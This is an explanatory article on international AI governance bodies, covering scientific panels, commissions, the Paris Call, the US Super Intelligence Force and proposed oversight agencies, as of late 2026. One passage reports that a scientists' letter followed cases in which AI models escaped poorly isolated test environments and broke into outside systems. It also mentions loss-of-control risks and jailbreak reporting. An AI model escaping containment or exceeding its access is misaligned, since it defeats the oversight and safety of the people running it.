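# International AI task forces and scientific advisory bodies: how they are built and whether they shape policy

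## What kinds of international AI body are there?

International AI bodies work across national borders to study artificial intelligence, advise governments on it or set rules for it. Governments, the United Nations and technology companies have proposed or created many of them since 2018, most after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Much of their work concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

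The usual argument for international AI bodies is that AI's harms cross borders. A system built in one country can help someone in another write malicious code or find a toxic compound, and the second country's regulators may have no authority over the developer. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, add that governments that see AI as a source of national advantage may be reluctant to regulate it at all. The paper's eleven authors include Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who has since led much of the international assessment work on AI, and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

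People who propose a new AI body often have the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in mind. The IPCC began in 1988 and grew out of scientists' meetings at Villach, Austria, in 1980 and 1985. AI has no single equivalent. *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, an essay on the AI policy site of the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich democracies), described the situation in late 2024 as a "patchwork", and it has grown since.

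### Five kinds of body

It is more useful to classify international AI bodies by what they produce than by their names, because organisers use "panel", "commission" and "task force" loosely. Scientific panels write assessments. High-level commissions issue recommendations or start joint projects, while task forces coordinate action by their own members. Networks of government testing institutes produce measurements, and some agencies have the power to carry out inspections or set binding standards. Each of these bodies works under a mandate, the written authority that sets what it may examine, whom it reports to and what it may not do.

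A scientific panel is a standing group of experts that governments or an international organisation appoint to write scientific assessments, which are structured reviews of existing research for policymakers. According to UN News' *AI explained*, the UN General Assembly created such a panel for AI in 2025, with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and write independent reports. Governments have much more control over the text at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Member states nominate its experts, and government delegates review key documents line by line with the scientists, though every change must agree with the underlying scientific report. A government that ignores either panel's findings breaks no rule and at most loses the excuse that the findings were unknown.

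High-level commissions bring together prominent politicians, executives and other leaders, largely chosen by the convener. WAM's *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission* (2026) reports that this recent example has more than 40 founding members, including heads of state, chief executives and heads of UN agencies. Members control the text of such a commission, so it tends to contain what political and business leaders can both accept. Governments face no penalty for ignoring it, so any effect has to come from the members, who can carry out the recommendations in the states and companies they run. Rwanda's president Paul Kagame, who co-chairs the new commission, made roughly this point at its launch when he said that its success would depend on cooperation between the public and private sectors, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

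Governments or officials form a task force around a specific problem, and its members are expected to act on its conclusions as well as advise. The best-known international example is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), founded in 1989 to combat money laundering. *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an opinion piece in IPS Journal by a former OECD chief of staff, proposes its founding as a model for AI. FATF members write the standards and then check one another's compliance through "mutual evaluation". This lets them see when a member ignores the standards, which a scientific panel cannot arrange. Ho and colleagues note that many states outside the full membership also adopt the standards because they consider it in their own interest.

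AI has no international body that works this way, but the United States now has a national one. Its Super Intelligence Force, under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, first met in October 2026. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the members will develop protocols for AI companies to warn the government of breaches and hacks, and plan to form a coordinating committee with the Justice Department and other agencies. They asked a separate council of science advisers to evaluate the risks, so even within one government, different people assess the risks and act on them.

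AI safety institutes are government bodies that study the risks of advanced AI models and, unlike the groups described above, test the models directly. Nine countries and the European Union belong to a network that began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Each government runs its own institute, and the institutes agree on shared guidance. They completed the first of this guidance in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by the British member, the AI Security Institute.

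No government has to follow that guidance, and the tests would not support a firm ruling. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, quote the British institute's caution that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Small changes to the wording of a prompt can shift a model's score considerably, and nobody can list in advance every dangerous ability worth testing for. Scholefield and colleagues nonetheless want a treaty that would turn a network of such institutes into an agency able to pause the development of a model whose risks it judges unacceptable.

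An agency with powers is based on an agreement among states, whose representatives normally negotiate its rules and oversee its staff. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for air travel. A state that ignores them faces direct consequences, since other states can close their airspace to flights from a jurisdiction without ICAO certification. Ho and colleagues suggest that countries could restrict imports of AI in the same way.

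No international AI body has such powers. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has the legal form, but its tasks are milder. Gokce (2026), in *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, reported that Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan were among the signatories, a year after China proposed the organization. According to *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), a report on the Russian business site Клерк.ру, WAICO will help members exchange experience and technology, align national strategies, and run joint research and teaching, but the report does not list inspection among its tasks.

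In September 2026, twenty-two political leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. Their statement is not binding and leaves the technical thresholds for later negotiation, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories. Two days after the statement's launch, Michael Kratsios, the American representative at the UN Security Council, opposed a global regulator and argued for national expertise with shared best practices, as reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

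The initiatives that followed in November were pledges and appeals. A call from Paris committed companies to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models, but the French presidency specified no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). At a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to begin talks on a common framework for managing AI risks, dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports. The summit's organisers were not seeking a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

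### The four models of Ho and colleagues

Ho and colleagues identified eight jobs that might need doing internationally. Four concern science and technology: safety research, consensus on opportunities and risks, the development of frontier AI, and wider access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as advanced chips. In 2023 they found several bodies working on consensus, some early standard-setting, and export controls on chips, but little help with applying standards and little oversight or certification. They then grouped the eight jobs into four idealised institutions.

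| Model | Purpose | Precedents | Main difficulties | Nearest of the five kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert consensus on opportunities and risks | IPCC; the ozone treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel | Political pressure; little existing research | Scientific panel |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them, possibly monitor compliance | FATF, ICAO, IAEA | Persuading states to join; keeping pace with AI | Task force or agency with powers, depending on how intrusive the monitoring is |
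| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or acquire advanced AI and widen access to it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Spread of dangerous technology; missing skills and infrastructure | None |
| AI Safety Project | Conduct technical safety research on a large scale | CERN, the particle physics laboratory; ITER, the fusion project | Access to companies' models; drawing researchers away from developers | Testing network, in part |

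The "Commission" in this scheme is a scientific panel and has little in common with a commission of presidents and chief executives. The scheme has no separate category for such high-level commissions. Ho and colleagues do count the "AI for Good" initiative of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, among the early efforts to build consensus, and the commission of the same name is part of that work. But this consensus is among leaders about what to do together, not among researchers about what the evidence shows.

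International bodies can monitor compliance in more or less intrusive ways. In the least intrusive, states report on their own compliance. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) examines whether countries have adopted its recommended rules and, in some cases, whether they enforce them. The most intrusive would be inspectors who visit large data centres, as International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors visit nuclear sites. Consensus gets harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive. A state may fear that inspectors will expose its secrets to an adversary, or that a rival will cheat undetected, and negotiators never agreed on verification for the Biological Weapons Convention.

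The four models also depend on one another. States that disagree about the risks have little reason to accept standards meant to reduce them, so a governance organisation would probably need the kind of shared account of the risks that a scientific panel writes. Ho and colleagues think this is worth attempting in most circumstances, but are not confident that a panel could produce such an account. They suspect that a body with broad political representation might fail to reach a scientific consensus, and that smaller, less formal panels might suit the pace of AI better.

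### What makes advice usable

Ho and colleagues suggest that an AI panel could borrow the IPCC's aim of being "policy-relevant" without being "policy-prescriptive". Such a panel would describe what is likely to happen under each option open to decision-makers, without recommending one. It could report that tests before release catch some dangerous abilities and miss others, but it would not say that governments should require those tests. This restraint protects the experts, because governments with opposed interests can accept the same finding more easily than the same instruction.

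In practice, the line between assessing evidence and recommending policy is less clear. According to UN News's summary of the UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026, the experts found that stronger independent evaluation and common standards "are needed" to keep AI systems safe and accountable. This can be read as a recommendation or as a claim about what safety and accountability require. The UN assigns the two jobs to separate bodies. Under the plan described in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026), the panel builds the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where member states meet, is meant to turn it into direction for policymakers.

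Researchers who study expert advice often judge it by its salience (whether it bears on a decision someone has to make), credibility (whether it is scientifically sound) and legitimacy (whether its users consider the process behind it fair). A body can have some of these qualities and lack others. The first International AI Safety Report, which the British government launched with 28 countries and the EU in 2023, had leading researchers behind it and appeared quickly. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, credit it with achieving a great deal in a short time, but point to its narrow scope and limited set of stakeholders. A government that had no part in the process could find the science sound and still not regard the report as its own.

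Improving one quality can weaken another. Giving more countries seats helps a body's legitimacy, but Ho and colleagues warn that broader representation may hinder scientific progress on such a contested subject. Salience depends on timing, and the UN panel's experts say that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

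These qualities are different from influence, which is called policy uptake and means a traceable change in a law, rule, budget or official decision that follows from a body's work. For example, it counts as uptake when a regulator rewrites a testing rule and cites a body's report as the reason, but not when a minister praises the report at a summit.

### Main bodies and agreements, 2018 to November 2026

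Scholefield and colleagues supply most of the dates up to January 2025.

- 2018: Nicolas Miailhe publishes an early call for an intergovernmental panel on AI.
- 2019: The OECD issues its AI Principles.
- 2020: The Global Partnership on AI begins work.
- 2021: UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, issues its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI.
- 2023: The G7 group of rich democracies starts the Hiroshima AI Process.
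- 2023: The UN sets up its High-Level Advisory Body on AI.
- 2023: Britain, with 28 countries and the EU, launches what becomes the International AI Safety Report.
- 2024: The Council of Europe produces its Framework Convention on AI.
- 2024: The Global Partnership on AI joins forces with the OECD's expert networks.
- 2024: Governments form the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.
- January 2025: The first full International AI Safety Report appears, with contributions from 33 countries.
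- July 2025: China proposes WAICO.
- 2025: The UN General Assembly establishes the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.
- 3 February 2026: More than 100 experts publish the second International AI Safety Report (2026).
- 1 July 2026: The UN panel releases its preliminary report.
- 6–7 July 2026: The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets in Geneva.
- 8 July 2026: The AI for Good Global Commission holds its launch in Geneva.
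- 16 July 2026: Twenty-nine countries sign the WAICO agreement in Shanghai.
- 23 July 2026: The renamed network of testing institutes announces its first best-practice guidance.
- 21 September 2026: Finland and Norway launch the call for a UN institution on frontier AI.
- 9 November 2026: Governments and seven companies back the Paris call on AI security.
- November 2026: China is the first of 38 founding members to approve the WAICO agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).
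- November 2026: The UN and Barbados host the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety.

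## How are bodies of politicians, technologists and executives set up?

Since 2023, political leaders and technology executives have tried several ways of working together on AI. Of the international attempts described here, only the AI for Good Global Commission has become a standing body with named members and a secretariat. The rest are a summit lunch, a signed declaration and a few proposals. The United States has set up a domestic task force alongside a voluntary agreement with six companies.

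### The AI for Good Global Commission

The ITU announced the Commission on 2 July 2026. Paul Kagame chairs it with Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business software company Salesforce. According to the Commission's *Strategic Overview*, the ITU provides the secretariat, and its secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, is permanent vice-chair.

ITEdgeNews' *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General launch AI for Good* lists 44 founding members, most of them from business. Twenty-seven come from companies or investment firms, eight from governments and six from international organisations such as UNESCO and the World Trade Organization. The other three represent a mobile operators' association, a group of business leaders and a technology foundation.

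Some of the executives come from companies at the centre of AI development, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Jack Clark of Anthropic. OpenAI and Meta have no one on the list. Many other members come from companies better known for using technology than for building AI models, such as Pfizer, FedEx and the steelmaker ArcelorMittal.

The government members are the presidents of Rwanda, Estonia and Iceland and ministers from Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Singapore and Togo. The American and Chinese governments have no seat (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*), and Estonia is the only EU country with one. The governments with the most authority over AI developers could therefore ignore the Commission without contradicting anything their own officials had agreed to.

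Neither the overview nor the Commission's website explains how the ITU chose these people. The website's current *About the Commission* page says only that more commissioners will join. It no longer lists civil society among the groups that the Commission brings together.

More than 45 civil society organisations, academics and other experts asked the ITU in an open letter for strong civil society representation on the Commission, according to ECNL's *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (2026). One signatory, the child safety researcher Sonia Livingstone, told Stokel-Walker that groups working with marginalised people are often the first to hear how AI harms them. Civil society groups did attend the wider Geneva events, but attending gave them no say over what the commissioners agree. The signatories' objection will stand unless some of the promised new seats go to such groups.

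The mandate is broad. The overview lists the limits of large language models, the shortage of reliable data in many languages, workforce readiness, the concentration of computing power and the effect of AI on young people's judgement. The website divides the work into trust, access, and the use of AI on global problems. Under "trust", commissioners are to examine how much intervention responsible AI development needs and who should intervene. This is the closest the mandate comes to regulation. Neither the overview nor the website mentions testing frontier models or the risk of people losing control of an AI system.

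Commissioners meet once a year at the ITU's AI for Good Global Summit. Their main product is the "call to action", which the website describes as a short statement of shared priorities and concrete initiatives. The Commission cannot make rules, and its published documents give no budget and place no duties on members. Stokel-Walker suggests that it could still make it harder for companies and states to go their own way. For that, the commissioners would have to agree on something specific enough for others to notice when a company or state departs from it.

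Members of the UN's AI for Good commission have not visibly acted together yet. Before the first meeting, on 8 July, Benioff told Axios for *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* that members would look for areas where they could act together, and named AI infrastructure, health, education, food security, disaster response, and trust and safety. The ITU later reported in *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) that commissioners "called for urgent action on trust, equitable access, and real-world AI solutions". It gave no project, sum of money or deadline for that action. The same press release announces a new group on the identity and behaviour of AI agents and more than $100 billion for connectivity, but these belong to other ITU programmes.

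The commissioners met again by video in the autumn to review progress and discuss next steps, according to KT Press' *Kagame Co-Chairs Global Commission Pushing for AI Benefits to Reach Everyone* (2026), which mentions no recommendation or project. A few months is a short time for a group that plans to meet once a year. But according to a statement on his website, Kagame said at the first meeting that "the objective isn't just to have a conversation" and that he wanted everything the members agreed on to lead to practical results.

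#### The Broadband Commission as a model

The ITU modelled the new Commission on the Broadband Commission, which it founded with UNESCO in 2010 to extend internet access, so the older body's record offers some evidence of what this design can do. Munga (2026), in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?*, counts more than seventy policy recommendations in fifteen annual reports. She also credits the Broadband Commission with starting lasting projects, including Giga, which connects schools to the internet. But by the time it concluded in 2025, it had missed several of its more ambitious targets, including getting everyone online. In Africa, only 36 per cent of people use the internet.

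The ITU says the Broadband Commission shaped policy debates and mobilised investment. Stokel-Walker takes the quarter of humanity still offline as a sign of the limits of voluntary initiatives. Neither claim shows how much difference the commission made, because nobody knows how many people would be offline without it. Judging the effect of the seventy recommendations would also require a record of which ones governments or funders acted on.

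Munga suggests work for the new Commission that outsiders could check more easily. African governments have proposed a $60 billion fund for AI infrastructure, but the fund has yet to start. She thinks the Commission's business members could help raise money for AI in developing regions. She also wants the Commission to work out practical responses to the risks and opportunities that the UN's scientific panel identifies. The General Assembly resolution that set up the panel already encourages UN agencies to use its findings when they help countries build skills and institutions.

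The Commission may find it easiest to begin with access, where Axios expected it to have the most success because governments disagree so widely about regulation. A telecoms company can pay for a network in Togo before anyone settles whether models need a licence. If the commissioners focus on access, they could do useful work and still have little effect on how companies manage the risks of frontier AI.

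### The G7 lunch at Évian

Executives can also join political leaders for a single meeting. France invited the heads or senior staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI, Salesforce and some start-ups to the G7 summit at Évian-les-Bains on 15–17 June 2026. They discussed regulation, networks and AI infrastructure with the leaders over a working lunch, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), which calls the invitation unprecedented.

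The host decided whom to invite, and the government leaders adopted nine declarations. In the one that dealt most directly with AI, which concerned children, governments promised to act together against AI-generated sexual abuse material and called for chatbots to suit the age of their users. The AI discussions also touched on supply chains and sharing information about incidents.

The leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, although the G7 had updated its reporting framework for AI companies only the month before. The G7 already used this framework to get companies to describe how they manage risk. The lunch created no secretariat or follow-up body, so any influence the executives had there would be hard to trace.

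### The Paris Call

Five months later the French president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered many of the same companies again to sign the Paris Call for AI safety and security. About 50 people took part in the meeting on 9 November, in Paris and by video. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The Élysée's version of the text, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), says the call builds on earlier work, including the Évian meeting.

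The Call is a declaration and has no chair, secretariat or budget of its own. Governments and companies join by signing. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the full text, which has three commitments.

The first is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It covers both misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control of a model. Signatories agreed to publish their evaluation findings in a standard format, without sensitive material, and to create a public repository for them. They also gave a role to the existing network of AI safety institutes, which could help countries in different regions obtain and compare results.

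The second commitment, on responsibility, contains most of the companies' promises. Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will also build mechanisms to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. Governments recognised that the law needs to make clear who is accountable when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders.

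The third is to share information and warn one another early. Signatories want to classify incidents in the same way and tell one another about serious cyber incidents and failures of control. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories agreed only to consider a permanent arrangement for sharing warnings, saying it would be worth "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

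#### Who signed

Published counts of the signatories differ. The Dutch government lists nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Stanciuc counts ten companies, adding Sakana AI, but only six states, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Late signatures cannot fully explain the difference, because each list includes names missing from the other.

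Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, even though Bessent took part in the discussions. A shared evaluation system would therefore begin without two of the largest developers or the governments of the two countries where most frontier AI is developed.

#### Does it lack teeth?

The French AI safety group CeSIA objected that the declaration lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc's report also notes that the declaration sets no shared risk limits. Such a limit might be a level of hacking ability above which no signatory would release a model. Without one, two companies could find the same danger, disclose it honestly and make opposite decisions about release while both complying with the declaration.

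The wording largely supports the objection. Developers promised to support evaluation by independent experts only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices, so a company that already lets outsiders test some of its models could carry on as before. The signatories also promised "strict compliance" with safety standards, but only those that national authorities have set or recognised, so the promise adds little to the law in countries with strict rules and requires nothing in countries that have none.

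Some of the promises are specific enough to check, though. In a year, anyone will be able to see whether the public repository exists and whether companies have put comparable results in it. The shutdown promise is harder to verify from outside, but it covers training and internal use, which rules on released products can miss. CeSIA's criticism is therefore strongest on enforcement. The Call sets no penalty for breaking a promise and names no one to decide whether a signatory has done so.

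### The American task force and the accord behind it

Unlike the Paris signatories, the United States government can investigate companies under existing law, and the largest developers are on its territory. So far it has relied mainly on the companies' cooperation.

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the voluntary accord, the companies committed to stronger internal controls, independent safety evaluations and board oversight of frontier development. It also encourages them to meet regularly and set safety standards together. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, sees this as an important concession by Trump because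 the president had recently talked of having the Justice Department watch the industry.

The White House set up the Super Intelligence Force days later to put the accord into practice. At its first meeting, the force commissioned a risk report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The report will cover cybersecurity, biosafety, control over models and accountability, according to UA.News' *President Trump's task force to commission report on AI risks*. The protocols for warning the government will also cover "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Members did not discuss new laws or regulations.

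That omission leaves the companies a good deal of freedom. Nguyen expects the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, to let the six form a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that sets rules for its own members. Clayton oversaw such a body in finance, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, when he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. Nguyen also expects the task force to give the AI version voluntary guidance and consider later whether it needs backing from an executive order or from Congress.

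Nguyen supports industry self-regulation but doubts that anyone would trust six companies to define safety and then judge themselves by it. He expects that, left alone, they would measure only whether AI can develop itself, how capable it is in fields such as hacking and biology, and how controllable it is. They could leave out harms to children or to privacy.

He proposes widening the membership to include government laboratories, public-interest groups, and hospitals and banks that use frontier AI. These members could appeal to a government overseer when the companies reject their advice. The financial regulator has thousands of members and an independent board with public-interest directors, so it is harder for a few firms to capture. An AI body with six founding members would lack both safeguards unless its founders or the government added them.

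The US government had already tried voluntary access to models. As Tanner and colleagues explain, an executive order in June 2026 created a framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, but it expressly ruled out compulsory licences. A separate government centre has agreements to test models from several of the same companies. The task force could use what officials learn from this access and testing, though nobody has yet said how the arrangements will work together.

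### Proposals for new bodies

#### An expert panel on AI safety

Executives have also proposed bodies that would be somewhat independent of them. In October 2023, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) called for a scientific panel inspired by the IPCC. Two of its seven authors, Mustafa Suleyman and Dario Amodei, were running AI companies at the time, and a third, Eric Schmidt, had run Google. The others included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the research institute that published the proposal.

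Their panel would regularly assess what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving and what risks follow. It would bring together experts from companies, universities, governments and civil society, and develop common measures of progress where none existed. Its proposers wanted it to have no regulatory or policymaking authority, arguing that it could inform governments better if it stayed out of politics.

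They also wanted the panel to protect companies' intellectual property, so that developers would feel able to share detailed information. This matters because a panel with no power to demand documents depends on what companies choose to show it. But the same protection could stop the experts from publishing the evidence for their most important findings. Readers would then have to take those findings on trust, and they would be less likely to trust a panel that included people from the companies.

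The IPAIS proposal called for stable funding that would keep the panel's analysis independent, but it did not name a source. It left other basic questions open too. No organisation called IPAIS followed, and much of its intended work went to the International AI Safety Report and then to the UN's scientific panel.

#### The "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models"

The political leaders who issued this call in September 2026 wanted a body with more authority. They came from 21 countries and the European Commission, and included Germany's Friedrich Merz, Canada's Mark Carney and Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out their three demands.

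Companies should be required to test models before release, and should give qualified outside experts enough access to judge the risks. Governments should agree on common standards, report serious incidents to one another and make sure every region has access to trusted evaluation. UN member states should consider a new body that would set standards, check compliance and call states together when AI abilities crossed agreed thresholds.

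The leaders did not create that body, and India, Japan, the United States, China, France and the United Kingdom did not join the call. But the Dutch list of signatories to the Paris Call, seven weeks later, includes Japan, France and the United Kingdom. The Paris text does not require every model to be tested before release, and it does not create a new body to verify compliance. This weaker wording may well have helped persuade the three countries to sign, but France and Britain also had other reasons to join one text and not the other. France was the host in Paris, and Britain's prime minister had said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement himself.

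#### The scientists' letter

In a letter on 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed a body with the narrower task of dealing with AI systems capable of advanced cyberattacks. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), it would set standards for containing these models and keep a registry of serious security incidents, which should eventually become public. The letter followed cases in which models had escaped poorly isolated test environments and broken into outside systems.

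The scientists want developers to start by "air-gapping" frontier models, or running them on machines with no connection to outside networks. They also want independent oversight, because they do not think voluntary commitments are enough. They want organisations that build or test such models to adopt strict containment immediately rather than wait for governments to agree on a formal system.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had taken a different view a few days earlier, telling Reuters that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risk of rogue AI systems. The disagreement is partly about geography. EU law can bind a company that offers its models in Europe, but a test that goes wrong on another continent may harm Europeans before any European regulator has heard of the model. A registry would help with this only if developers outside the EU had to report to it.

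#### A body on the Financial Action Task Force model

The former OECD chief of staff who wrote in IPS Journal comes closest to proposing an international task force in the sense used here. She supports the Finnish-Norwegian initiative behind the "Call for Control", but wants it to include compulsory risk registries and an emergency mechanism. She also thinks governments should decide what the body has to do before they argue about its legal form.

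She would give it an independent technical staff and suggests the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention as a model for handling their findings. Under the convention, a technical body prepares an assessment of each country, and members approve it by "consensus minus one", so no country can block a report alone. This rule would be useful for AI because a state with a large AI industry would have an obvious reason to veto criticism of its own oversight.

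She is less sure who would represent each country. The Basel Committee of banking supervisors works because its members do roughly the same job at home. She notes that few countries have an AI ministry, and that those ministries cannot investigate or punish companies. An international task force of such officials could agree on rules that its members had no power to apply at home. By the time of the Paris meeting, governments had not founded this body or those proposed in the September call and the scientists' letter.

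### How they compare

Nearly all the plans from autumn 2026 include some form of incident reporting, but the reports would go to different recipients. American developers would report to their own government. The Paris signatories would share information among companies and governments, through channels they have yet to design. Only the scientists ask for a registry that the public could eventually read. Who receives a report affects how much pressure it can create, since a government may keep quiet about an incident at a company it regards as a national asset.

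The table also shows that company heads who joined as members or signatories have accepted either voluntary duties or no duties. Political leaders, scientists and a former official have proposed compulsory duties, but none of these proposals has been adopted.

| Body or agreement | Members | Control of the text | Duties on members | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Good Global Commission (2026) | 27 people from business, 8 from governments, 9 others | Commissioners issue joint calls to action | None stated | None |
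| G7 lunch at Évian (2026) | G7 leaders, with AI executives as guests | Government leaders adopt the declarations | None on the companies | None |
| Paris Call (2026) | At least 9 states and 9 companies | Signatories | Disclose risks, build shutdown mechanisms, share information on incidents | None of its own; relies on national authorities |
| White House accord (2026) | The US president and six company heads | Signatories | Internal controls, outside evaluation, board oversight | None |
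| Super Intelligence Force (2026) | A US government group under Jay Clayton | Science advisers write the risk report | Reporting protocols for developers, still in preparation | Existing powers of US agencies |
| IPAIS (proposed 2023) | Experts from companies, universities, governments and civil society | Experts | None on states or companies | None |
| Body in the "Call for Control" (proposed 2026) | UN member states | Not settled | Common standards; compulsory testing by developers | Checks on compliance |
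| Body in the scientists' letter (proposed 2026) | Not settled | Not settled | Containment standards and incident reports | Independent oversight |
| Body in IPS Journal (proposed 2026) | States | Technical staff draft and states approve, if it follows the OECD example | Compulsory risk registries | Country assessments, on the same example |

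## How are the two international scientific reports on AI made?

Two groups of experts now write regular international assessments of AI. One produces the International AI Safety Report, and the other is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Yoshua Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel. He can settle the safety report's wording himself, but on the UN panel he is one of 40 members who have to reach broad agreement.

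### The International AI Safety Report

The report began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where the British government and its partners commissioned a review of the science on risks from advanced AI. Pouget and colleagues point out that Britain alone wrote the rules for the report. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gives the chair the final say over the report's scope, writers and content, including the wording. He appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers who guide them, and all their names are public.

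Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. The participants at Bletchley nominate 31 representatives and the UN adds one. The panel meets at least twice for each report and comments on the drafts. The chair tries to find wording that everyone accepts, and decides alone if that fails. Panel members who still disagree can have their view printed in a footnote or an appendix.

Ireland's representative used this right in the May 2024 interim report and "noted concern that the general tone of the report is excessively negative". The objection did not change the text, but readers can see which country's nominee raised it.

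A secretariat recruits the writers, collects the panel's comments and coordinates the edits. Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) did this work for the first report. Pouget and colleagues thought the institute's technical knowledge helped a great deal and doubted that the UN could match it.

The writers must say where experts agree and where and why they disagree, but they may not recommend policies. They may cite high-quality sources that have not been peer-reviewed, because the field moves too fast to wait for review. They had no way to use classified or company data, or to gather views from the public.

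The scope is also narrow. The interim report covered what general-purpose AI can do, how well researchers can test it and make it safer, and its risks, such as malicious use and wider effects on society. It left out recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which already affect many people, and did not assess AI's benefits.

British officials planned two versions for 2024. The interim report was ready for the Seoul summit that May, and the full report followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. A second full edition came out in February 2026, with shorter updates in between. The 2024 rules formally covered only the first report, but the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice, which looks ahead to the second edition, describes the same basic arrangement, in which Bengio is chair and an international panel advises him.

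### What the UN panel may and may not do

In September 2024, UN member states agreed to create a scientific panel as part of the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology. They took another eleven months to agree on the panel's terms, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025 as resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

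The panel must write one summary report a year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and can add shorter briefs on topics of its choice. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Negotiators added "but non-prescriptive" late, according to *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, a summary by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy.

The panel cannot cover military AI, including autonomous weapons, but some of its subjects also have military uses. For example, its first report describes how AI models found old flaws in widely used operating systems and browsers. The panel can discuss what criminals might do with that ability, but not how a state might use it in war.

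### Choosing the 40 members

Negotiators considered several ways to choose the experts. One draft gave the job to an independent appointment committee. Under the next draft, the UN secretary-general would draw up a closed list of 40 names after an open call, and the General Assembly would appoint them. The Assembly adopted this version, so member states could only accept or reject the list.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied in September and October 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported that staff from the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the applications. Under the resolution, the secretary-general had to weigh expertise, geography and gender, and give "due consideration" to governments' nominations. He could choose no more than two people of the same nationality or from the same organisation,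 and nobody who worked for the UN.

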